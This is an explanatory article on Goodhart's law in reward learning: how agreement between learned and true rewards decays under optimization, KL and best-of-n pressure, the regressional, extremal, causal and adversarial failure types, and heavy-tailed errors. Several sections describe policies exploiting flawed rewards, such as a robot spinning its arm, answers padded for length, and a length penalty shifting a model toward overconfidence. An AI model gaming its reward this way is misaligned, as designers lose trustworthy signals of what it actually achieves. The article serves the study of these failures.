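# How agreement between learned and true rewards decays under increasing optimization pressure

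## What does it mean for a learned reward to agree with the true one, and how is optimization pressure measured?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that score highly on a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens. For most things that people care about, nobody can write this rule down, so engineers estimate it from demonstrations, comparisons or ratings. The estimate is called the *learned reward*, or proxy. The *true reward* scores outcomes as the designer or the observed person actually values them, and it is usually unavailable. A learned reward can match the true one on every case used to check it and still mislead a system that searches hard for high scores. This is a form of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace its best-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn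 Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a program records a commuter's routes for a year and infers a reward based on travel time, tolls and fuel. When the city closes a bridge, the reward correctly predicts her detour, and the developers count this as a successful test. They then give the reward to a planner that can search every road, speed and departure time, including combinations she never tried. How much the test justifies trusting the planner depends on what kind of agreement the test measured and how hard the planner searches.

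### Policies and the places they visit

The commuter's drive can be modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has states (where she is), actions (which way she turns), probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ below one that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Closing the bridge changes the transition probabilities but not the reward. This is a sensible test because a reward that captured her reasons should still apply on the new map, while a memorized list of turns would not.

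Inferring a reward from observed behaviour in this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Rewards for language models mostly come from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead. People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and a neural network, the *reward model*, learns to score each response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual fit, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Training then moves the language model from its starting point, the *base policy*, towards responses with high scores.

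Measuring how this affects the true reward requires a stand-in for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold reward model*, as the stand-in. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. The gold model can easily score any policy, but it cannot be used to measure any gap between its labels and what people actually want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

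One more object does a lot of work in the theory. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state s and takes each action a there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries sum to one. The policy's return J(π), its expected discounted reward on the same scale, is therefore a weighted sum, J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a). If the commuter almost never drives on a farm track, even a large disagreement between two rewards about that track barely changes her return. Optimizing the policy can make the disagreement matter more, because it changes the weights μ(s, a).

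### Four senses of agreement

*Correlation* is the loosest sense of agreement. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In the paper's traffic simulator, average vehicle speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The definition specifies a distribution because a correlation means very little without one. It allows unlimited disagreement wherever the base policy seldom goes, which Laidlaw and colleagues consider a merit because realistic proxies do differ greatly from the true reward in rare states.

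*Ranking accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which the learned reward scores the preferred response highest. It is popular because it requires preference labels but no true scores. The benchmark by Malik and colleagues has four responses per prompt. In most categories one is right and three are wrong, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%.

*Policy ordering* is a far more demanding kind of agreement, which requires two rewards to prefer the same policy in every pair. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem that two rewards agree in this sense in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of three harmless changes.

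- Multiplying the reward by a positive constant.
- Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from s to s′, in effect a bonus for entering a state that the agent repays on leaving it.
- Shifting reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

The numerical distance between two rewards is a poor measure of how well they agree. The rewards εR and −εR can be made arbitrarily close by shrinking ε, but they still rank all policies in opposite orders.

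*Regret* is the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best available one. It is what the commuter would care about. Skalse and colleagues connect it to policy ordering through a family of distances d that equal zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, the true loss from moving to π₂ satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

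where J is the true return and U a constant for the environment. They also prove the converse: whenever d is above zero, some pair of policies exists for which the loss is at least proportional to d. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) applies the same criterion to rewards inferred from behaviour. The catch is that computing d takes both rewards, and the commuter's true reward is precisely what nobody has.

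A small example shows how much the four can differ. A base policy gives five responses with equal probability, and two learned rewards, P and Q, score them.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward P | Learned reward Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 5 |

P has a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward and ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly, while Q has a correlation of 0.76 and ranks eight correctly. But a system that picks the highest-scoring option chooses E under P, with a regret of 3, and D under Q, with a regret of zero. P does worse here because its one ranking error is placing E above D, the best option. Neither reward orders all policies correctly.

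In trained systems, accuracy also predicts policy performance only loosely. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, used each in turn as the gold model, and optimized policies against the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policies' results was 0.75 when optimization meant choosing the best of several samples, and 0.61 when it meant training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results from choosing the best of 16 responses. The scores were much less predictive of results with PPO. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced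 similarly good policies, and some top scorers failed to help a policy that came from a different model lineage.

Part of the reason is that ranking accuracy weights all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's current average, because training moves probability away from that response anyway. A wrong score on a response that the policy almost never produces also matters little, at least over a limited stretch of training. Adjusting ranking accuracy for these effects generally helped, but across 13 reward models and four language models, the correlation between adjusted accuracy and gains in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to everything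 the base policy produces will also train it slowly, however accurate its rankings. Regret therefore depends on the starting policy and the optimizer as well as the reward, so it can't be determined from the reward alone.

### Measures of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a procedure favours high learned reward. The simplest procedure to reason about is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Here n measures the pressure, and n = 1 applies none.

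For comparison with other procedures, researchers usually convert n into a *KL divergence*, the average over the new policy's responses y of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the base policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The conversion takes a few lines. Give each response its rank u between 0 and 1 in the base policy's distribution of learned reward, and suppose that ties never occur. A single draw has a uniform u. The largest of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the ratio of new to old probability. The average of its logarithm is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n. Hence

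KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10 this gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats. For n = 1,000 it gives about 5.9 nats. Increasing n another sixtyfold to 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried, adds only about four nats, for a total of about 10.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time. The divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For the five responses in the table, the maximum is log 5, about 1.61 nats. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. This is plausible for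 long free-form answers at moderate n, but false for one-word answers.

*Temperature* varies optimization pressure continuously. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a temperature α in two ways. They either add α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward, or choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the best return obtainable after the action. A large α leaves the policy nearly random and a small one makes it nearly greedy. They report pressure as e^(−α), which rises from 0 to 1 as α falls. Similarly, RLHF commonly maximizes learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The exact solution multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is its learned reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

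That formula implies that the effects of weak and strong optimization pressure depend on different features of the same reward. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies rewards for robot policies, shows that under weak optimization a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean learned reward exceeds the overall mean. Under strong optimization, the change in its frequency depends on its share of the upper tail of rewards. A type of failure with a below-average mean reward but a few very high scores would therefore become less frequent at first and later dominate.

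*Training steps* are the easiest measure to count, but they are the hardest to compare because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch and the algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty.

### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

KL is a good measure of optimization pressure within one method, where the results of Gao and colleagues follow clean trends, but not across methods. Their reinforcement learning runs used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same amount of optimization, and also the same amount of overoptimization, the range in which learned reward still rises while true reward falls. Best-of-n needs unusually little KL to raise learned reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports numerical tests with more than 1,000 possible outcomes and n up to 1,000, in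 which the best-of-n distribution stayed within 0.01 nats of the one that gets the most learned reward for a given KL. A trained policy can also increase KL through changes unrelated to reward. For example, if it starts opening every answer with the same harmless phrase, KL rises but both rewards may stay the same. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against learned reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

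The opposite error is more worrying, because KL can be small even when optimization pressure is high. Suppose the base policy gives some response with probability one in a million, and the learned reward scores it at 10,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds less than 0.01 nats to the KL and raises the average learned reward by about 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, meaning that extreme values are more common than under exponential decay, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL. The reward models measured in the paper looked mostly light-tailed, so the result shows a limit on what KL can guarantee but doesn't describe ordinary training.

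Logged KL values can also be hard to compare across studies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on legal questions, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33 between training steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007. That KL looks negligible next to the 10 nats of Gao and colleagues. Some of the difference may arise because training software often averages KL over tokens, whereas the best-of-n formula covers whole responses.

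### Falling agreement and rising reward

Optimization pressure changes the set of cases on which agreement matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore study the correlation between measure and goal within the top fraction α of cases as ranked by the measure (their α is unrelated to the temperature above). This correlation can fall while the average true reward of the selected cases keeps rising. In the table of five responses, P scores D and E highest but ranks them in the wrong order, so the correlation within that pair is −1. Their average true reward is 8.5, compared with 4.6 for all five.

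The same thing happens with smooth distributions. Suppose the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent normal error with standard deviation 1/3.

| Share kept, by learned reward | Correlation within that share | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Top 1% | 0.68 | 2.53 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.62 | 3.19 |

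El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the true reward and the error are normally distributed, the correlation between learned and true reward falls to zero as selection increases, though extremely slowly. Gao and colleagues derive that each extra unit of learned reward still brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a unit of true reward. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the error. Here it is 0.9, however far selection goes.

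A fall in correlation among the selected cases therefore doesn't prove that true reward has begun to fall, although sometimes it has. Best-of-n with reward P raises the average true reward from 4.6 at n = 1 to about 7.5 at n = 6. As n increases further, the average falls towards 7.0, the true reward of response E.

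## In what ways can a measure that tracks a goal stop tracking it?

Reward P misleads because of a single ranking error, but measures can fail for other reasons. The case that gave Goodhart's law its name came from monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, whether it could predict how much money people would want to hold. As Goodhart recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997), his estimates showed a fairly stable relation between money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending its direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead, a change it made in 1971. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, then grew far faster than the estimates implied. Goodhart attributes much of this to the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest. Arguably, some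 borrowers could now profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back in a bank.

Similar relations broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the one using the central bank's preferred definition of money almost always broke down worst. Goodhart generalized this observation in a joking footnote, written for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control.

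The footnote gives no reason for the collapse. In 2017 the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed four reasons: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. He then developed them with David Manheim. Their 2018 paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describes a decision maker who cannot see how well each possible state of the world serves the goal, and so accepts only states that score at least c on some measure. Raising c increases the pressure. Selecting among existing states this way is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures also require an intervention, an action that changes the states themselves.

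The length of a chatbot's answers can illustrate all three, and it is a problem in practice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often give long answers high scores whether or not they are helpful.

### Selecting for error

In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for a high measure also selects for error in the measure. The simplest model is M = G + X, where M is the measure, G the goal and X independent noise. A case with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably has a high X too, so its G tends to be lower than its M suggests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives an example in *New paper*, its announcement of the paper. Height helps in basketball, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m), and a random 7-foot person would probably not be as good.

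Length works the same way if better answers tend to be longer but length also varies for unrelated reasons, such as repetition. The longest of a hundred answers is then probably better than average but also more repetitive, and it will rarely be the best.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, connects this to the optimizer's curse. An estimate can be right on average across all options and still be too high, on average, for whichever option looks best. A Bayesian estimate avoids this bias by moving each score towards typical values of the goal. This often leaves the choice unchanged but sometimes improves it. Suppose true values are normally distributed with variance 1, and the measure adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. Two options measured at 9.3 and −9.1 almost certainly have true values of −0.7 and 0.9, so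 the Bayesian estimate favours the second even though the raw measure favours the first. The correction works only if the assumed distribution is roughly right, and the calculation is often intractable.

Ordinary held-out data reveal regressional error. If a validator has true scores for answers not used to fit the reward, the scatter of those scores around the learned scores shows how large the noise is. The validator can also check how good the top-scoring answers are. However, held-out data cannot reveal an error that the labels share. If raters mistake repetition for thoroughness, new ratings from the same people will contain the same mistake.

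*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that an imperfect measure which still rises with the goal is still a good measure, and that no regularity has collapsed. Taller players are still better on average, even at 7 feet. The post would reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation, but it acknowledges that people may underestimate how large that error is when two variables are highly correlated.

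Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. They keep the regressional type because they regard it as the most fundamental, since no inexact measure can avoid it. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) equates this type with "Goodhart's curse", the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. The objection to the name holds only if the measure keeps rising with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it may not when the error is sufficiently long-tailed, so the name fits some regressional failures better than others.

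### Leaving the range where the relation held

In *extremal Goodhart*, selecting for high values of a measure leads to cases unlike those in which its relation to the goal was observed. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but as MIRI points out, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk.

Gao and colleagues use length as their example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, even though extra words eventually stop helping. To see how good such a reward can look, suppose the true quality of an answer with L words is (L − L²/1000)/10, which peaks at 500 words. The training answers have between 100 and 300 words, and the learned reward is a straight line that matches the true quality at both ends of that range.

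| Words | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 9 |
| 200 | 16 | 15 |
| 300 | 21 | 21 |
| 500 | 25 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 63 |

For answer lengths spread evenly from 100 to 300 words, the learned reward and the true quality have a correlation of 0.996, and they rank every pair of answers identically. Lengthening answers from 300 to 500 words still improves them. By 1,000 words, the learned reward has tripled, but the true quality has fallen to zero.

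Manheim and Garrabrant call this variety *model insufficiency*. The same relation holds everywhere, but the fitted model omits terms that are small in the observed range and large outside it. Their other variety is a *change in regime*, in which the relation changes past some threshold. Wind speed, for instance, depends on height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect model of the lower air would fail there. For answers, the threshold might be the length at which a chat window stops displaying text.

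More held-out answers of 100 to 300 words would make the estimate of the relation in that range more precise, but no number of them would expose the failure in the table. The validator has to test longer answers. A trial run of gentle optimization might also miss the failure, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls this type "especially scary".

Extremal failure is distinct from regressional failure, although in both the cases that score highest on the measure fall short on the goal. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, which could be a matter of degree, but a mathematical example separates the two more clearly. Suppose measure and goal both have standard normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.8. When the measure is u, the goal averages 0.8u, however large u becomes. This is regressional failure alone, and selecting harder always raises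 the goal's average. Now suppose a physical limit rules out every case in which the squares of measure and goal sum to more than 25. At a measure of 3, the goal still averages about 2.4. At 4.9 it cannot exceed 1.0, and at the maximum of 5 it must be zero.

Selecting harder now makes things worse, although the noise is the same as before. The limit falls below the old trend only when the measure is above about 3.9, which happens in fewer than one case in 20,000, so the overall correlation stays close to 0.8. In practice, the validator can't tell from a single disappointing top-scoring case whether noise or a limit was responsible.

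### Acting on the measure without acting on the goal

In *causal Goodhart*, someone raises a measure in a way that does not also raise the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example that people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one will not make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where the intervention can happen, each of which can be illustrated with a school.

- On a shared cause of measure and goal. A teacher trains general test-taking skills, which raise scores on two correlated tests. The outcome may be better than before, but one score now reveals less about the other.
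- On a step between goal and measure. Learning normally produces good exam answers, which produce good grades, but the teacher hands out the answers in advance.
- On the measure itself. The teacher changes the grades.

In the length example, the shared cause is informativeness. Informative answers are better and also tend to be longer, so quality and length correlate even if length contributes nothing. The average quality *given* a length, E[Q | L = ℓ], therefore rises with ℓ. The average quality after someone *sets* the length by padding, written E[Q | do(L = ℓ)] in causal inference, stays flat or falls. A reward model fitted to natural answers learns the first average, but the second determines what happens to quality when a policy learns to pad.

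Gao and colleagues use the same example but regard causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. They treat noise as one kind of feature that correlates with a high measure without contributing to the goal, and they would expect both types to look similar in their experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the two more sharply. In their account, someone who misunderstands the causal structure but only selects among existing cases gets a worse regressional failure or an extremal one, never a causal one.

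By that criterion, best-of-n sampling is safe from causal failure. The longest of several natural answers is still likely to be informative, because sampling doesn't change what makes answers long. The exact solution to KL-penalized training also only selects, since it reweights the base policy's responses by their learned reward. Among responses to the same prompt with equal learned reward, it preserves the proportions of padded and informative answers. This supports Gao and colleagues, at least for the idealized optimizer. An actual training run adjusts weights that all responses share, so the policy can learn to pad its answers in general, and those proportions need not be preserved.

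A causal failure can pass every observational test because held-out cases come from the same process that created the correlation. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted rewards to 52,326 preference pairs per task, then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

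| Task | Held-out accuracy of learned reward | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failure. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward had access to joint angles and velocities, which do not affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such features, performance improved drastically, but held-out accuracy improved only slightly.

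The learned reward for their feeding robot favoured a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, whereas the task requires a small absolute distance. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the person's head. Few training runs went there, so this is at least as much an extremal failure as a causal one.

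Observational data do not directly show how length alone affects a reward model's score, because correctness and length vary together. A validator could instead intervene by padding a set of answers without changing their content, then having both people and the reward model score the two versions. If only the reward model's scores rise, the model is rewarding length itself. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models for steps in mathematical reasoning, defines the effect of length in this way, as the change in score when length varies and correctness stays fixed.

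A change of environment can have the same effect. Suppose the commuter's fastest route passes a bakery, and the inferred reward gives her credit for passing bakeries instead of for saving time. More drives on the same roads would only confirm it. Once the bridge closes and the fastest detour has no bakery, the two explanations predict different routes, and her choice shows which is wrong. But the test can only distinguish explanations that predict different choices under the new conditions. If every available detour with a toll also saves fuel, her choice won't show which of the two she cares about.

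Correcting a known bias in the reward can shift optimization toward another bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a reward that included a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither the increase in confidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred without the penalty. They conclude that the penalty had redirected optimization from length to expressed confidence. A correction can also go too far, because length can carry some information about quality.

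They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably tell a removed bias from one that has moved or been overcorrected, even if the validator knows the true reward of every test response. Testing the optimized policy's own responses while tracking several possible biases can distinguish the three cases. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with the evidence needed to certify that it had removed a bias.

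### Other agents with other goals

*Adversarial Goodhart* arises when agents with different goals exploit the measure. For example, aspiring basketball players can lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect in this category, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes.

A validation test may miss this type, because the agents have little reason to manipulate a measure before anyone relies on it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse a case in which a regression is fitted to clean data and agents later alter their inputs at a known cost. When that cost is quadratic, the resulting bias is proportional to the strength of the ridge penalty, a standard protection against overfitting. Held-out clean data would contain no manipulation. *Embedded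 Agency* suggests that the four types tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial as optimization increases. Gao and colleagues considered the models in their experiments too weak for the adversarial type.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this category is too broad and suggests splitting it by how the incentives go wrong. In some cases the best-scoring outcome is bad, while in others that outcome is right but the incentives along the way are wrong. For example, an agent learning to cross a room might walk out of bounds because ending the episode loses it fewer points than continuing. Agents that corrupt the information they report might form another group.

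Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had already called the adversarial type less clear than the others. In his later view, misaligned goals or poor coordination trigger every failure involving several agents, but the failure itself works through one of the single-agent mechanisms. The British banks of the early 1970s fit that description. The relation broke because the new rules had changed what made deposits grow, which is a causal failure, although the case looks adversarial because the banks were pursuing their own profits.

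## How does the shape of the errors decide whether more selection helps?

Every imperfect measure suffers regressional failure, but the damage varies widely. In the mildest cases, the true value still rises by a fixed share of each increase in the measure. In the worst cases, selecting harder undoes the gains from gentler selection. The difference depends on how common very large errors are, which an ordinary correlation barely reflects.

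### Normal errors

In the model M = G + X, suppose first that the goal G (the true reward) and the error X are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances a and b. A case can reach the score m in many ways, since a goal of g only needs an error of m − g. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−g²/2a − (m − g)²/2b)

The exponent is quadratic in g, so among cases that score m the goal is also normal, centred where the exponent is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives g/a = (m − g)/b, and solving for g yields the fixed fraction described earlier:

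E[G | M = m] = m · a/(a + b) = m · Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(X))

The correlation ρ between G and M is √(a/(a + b)), so the fraction in the formula is ρ². With a correlation of 0.9, selection delivers 81% of the apparent gain on average, however strong the selection is. Cases that score 10 points above the mean are on average 8.1 points better than the mean, and cases that score 100 points above it are on average 81 points better.

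This happens because, in a normal distribution, the log-probability of a deviation falls with the square of its size, so two medium deviations are far more likely than one of their combined size. A very high score therefore almost always reflects both a good case and an error in its favor.

### Errors with longer tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also apply their test, the correlation between G and M within the top fraction α of cases, to other error distributions. Their ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, which makes the overall correlation 1/√(1 + ε²). They call Goodhart's law *weak* when the correlation within the top fraction is near zero, so pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and *strong* when that correlation is negative, so pushing further is harmful.

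When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the slow decline in correlation described earlier eventually follows 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). Once it does, going from the top 10⁻⁶ of cases to the top 10⁻²⁴ only halves the correlation.

Suppose the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Once the threshold m is above 1, even a perfect case needs some error to pass it. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the expected excess is the same however much error a case needed. How far a case clears the threshold is therefore independent of its goal. For all m above 1, the correlation is exactly zero and the average goal stays constant, which is a weak Goodhart's law.

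A power-law error has a density proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum. Errors above x exceed it by x/(β − 2) on average, so the expected excess grows with x. Among the cases that pass a high threshold, those with the lowest goal values needed the largest errors to pass, so they also tend to overshoot by the most. The highest scores then tend to go with lower goal values, which is a strong Goodhart's law. The correlation between score and goal among the top cases can be as low as −1/2 even when typical errors are tiny.

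The next table gives the average goal among the cases kept. In every column, the goal is uniform and the overall correlation is 0.99. The power law has β = 3.5.

| Share kept, by measure | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
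| Top millionth | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

With power-law error, the average goal peaks at about 0.97 when selection keeps around the top 3.5%, then falls back towards 0.5, the average without selection, as selection tightens. When m is huge, an error of m − 1 is hardly more likely than an error of m, so good cases lose their advantage over bad ones.

The three kinds of error are practically indistinguishable in the top 10%. The columns differ clearly in the top 0.1%, but a validator with 1,000 held-out cases would have only about one case there. A measured correlation of 0.99 is therefore compatible with all three outcomes of further selection.

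El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer rough thresholds for how far selection can safely go. For power-law error, they warn against keeping a share much smaller than ε, which is the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99 and nearly half at 0.9. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. For normal error, the limit is exp(−1/(2ε²)), or about one case in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. Even at that limit, the correlation within the selected cases is about 0.7 and the average goal is still rising. These thresholds are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and in the power-law column above, selection keeps helping well past the top 14%.

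A heavy tail in the goal can reverse the result. When both the goal and the error follow power laws, an extreme score almost always comes from whichever has the heavier tail. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among the top cases approaches 1, and the measure becomes more trustworthy as selection gets stronger. The correlation turns negative if the error's tail is heavier, though possibly only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, with ε = 1/256, this happened only around the top four-millionth of cases.

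Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) later redefined these terms in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classifying outcomes mainly by what happens to the goal. They add a *benign* Goodhart's law, in which the correlation falls to zero but the goal still rises to its maximum, as it does with normal error. In their weak version, the average goal stays below its maximum, and in their strong version it falls to its minimum. The power-law column is strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one, because the average goal returns to 0.5 rather than 0.

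### Where the dividing line falls

Kwa and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx) times the probability of exceeding x grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

Their first result on selection by threshold needs a slightly stronger condition, that the error is *subexponential*. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high threshold about twice as often as a single error does, because a sum that large almost always comes from one huge error rather than two medium ones. If the error is also independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of the selected cases returns to the average of all cases as the threshold rises.

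The proof divides the possible true rewards into four ranges. For ordinary true rewards, the tail of the error is so flat that all values are almost equally likely to pass the threshold, so the distribution of true reward keeps its original shape. The proof then shows that extreme true rewards, and combinations of a fairly high true reward with a fairly large error, are too rare to matter.

The average true reward of the selected cases grows without limit as selection increases if the error is independent of the true reward, the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit.

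The first theorem also applies to a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. In their numerical results for log-normal error and a bounded goal, the average goal rose, fell and then rose to a new high, though they were unsure how reliable the calculation was. Log-normal errors are subexponential, so even if the second rise is real, the average must eventually return to where it started.

These limits can matter at realistic sample sizes. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. Wherever the error's variance was finite, they gave the true reward twice the error's standard deviation. With normal error, true reward rose throughout. They also tried six combinations with log-normal errors or errors from Student's t-distribution, which has power-law tails. In five, true reward began to decline when n was around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked much later. With errors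 from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, optimization never noticeably increased true reward.

### Why a KL limit may not help

A KL penalty is meant to keep a policy close to the responses on which its reward model is reliable. It can fail because shifting a tiny amount of probability towards a response with a huge score adds little to the KL divergence, as in the earlier one-in-a-million example.

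Kwa and colleagues' proof makes this precise. To raise the average learned reward by about c, choose a high level t and shift just enough probability to give rewards above t a total probability of c/t. Since each of these rewards is at least t, they contribute at least c to the average. If rewards above t had probability p under the base policy, the KL cost is approximately

(c/t) · log((c/t)/p)

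The table shows what it takes to raise the average by at least 10 in this way, for a power-law tail with p = t⁻³ and an exponential tail with p = e^(−t).

| Level t | KL with power-law tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power-law tail, targeting rarer responses achieves the same gain with almost no KL divergence, but with the exponential tail, the growing rarity of the responses cancels that reduction. Raising that average by 10 then takes at least about 7.6 nats.

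A language model can make this kind of shift one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed under the base policy, a companion theorem shows that its average can move only slightly when KL is small. A policy can therefore have a very large learned reward and almost no KL, while its true reward is no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. This part of the argument does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

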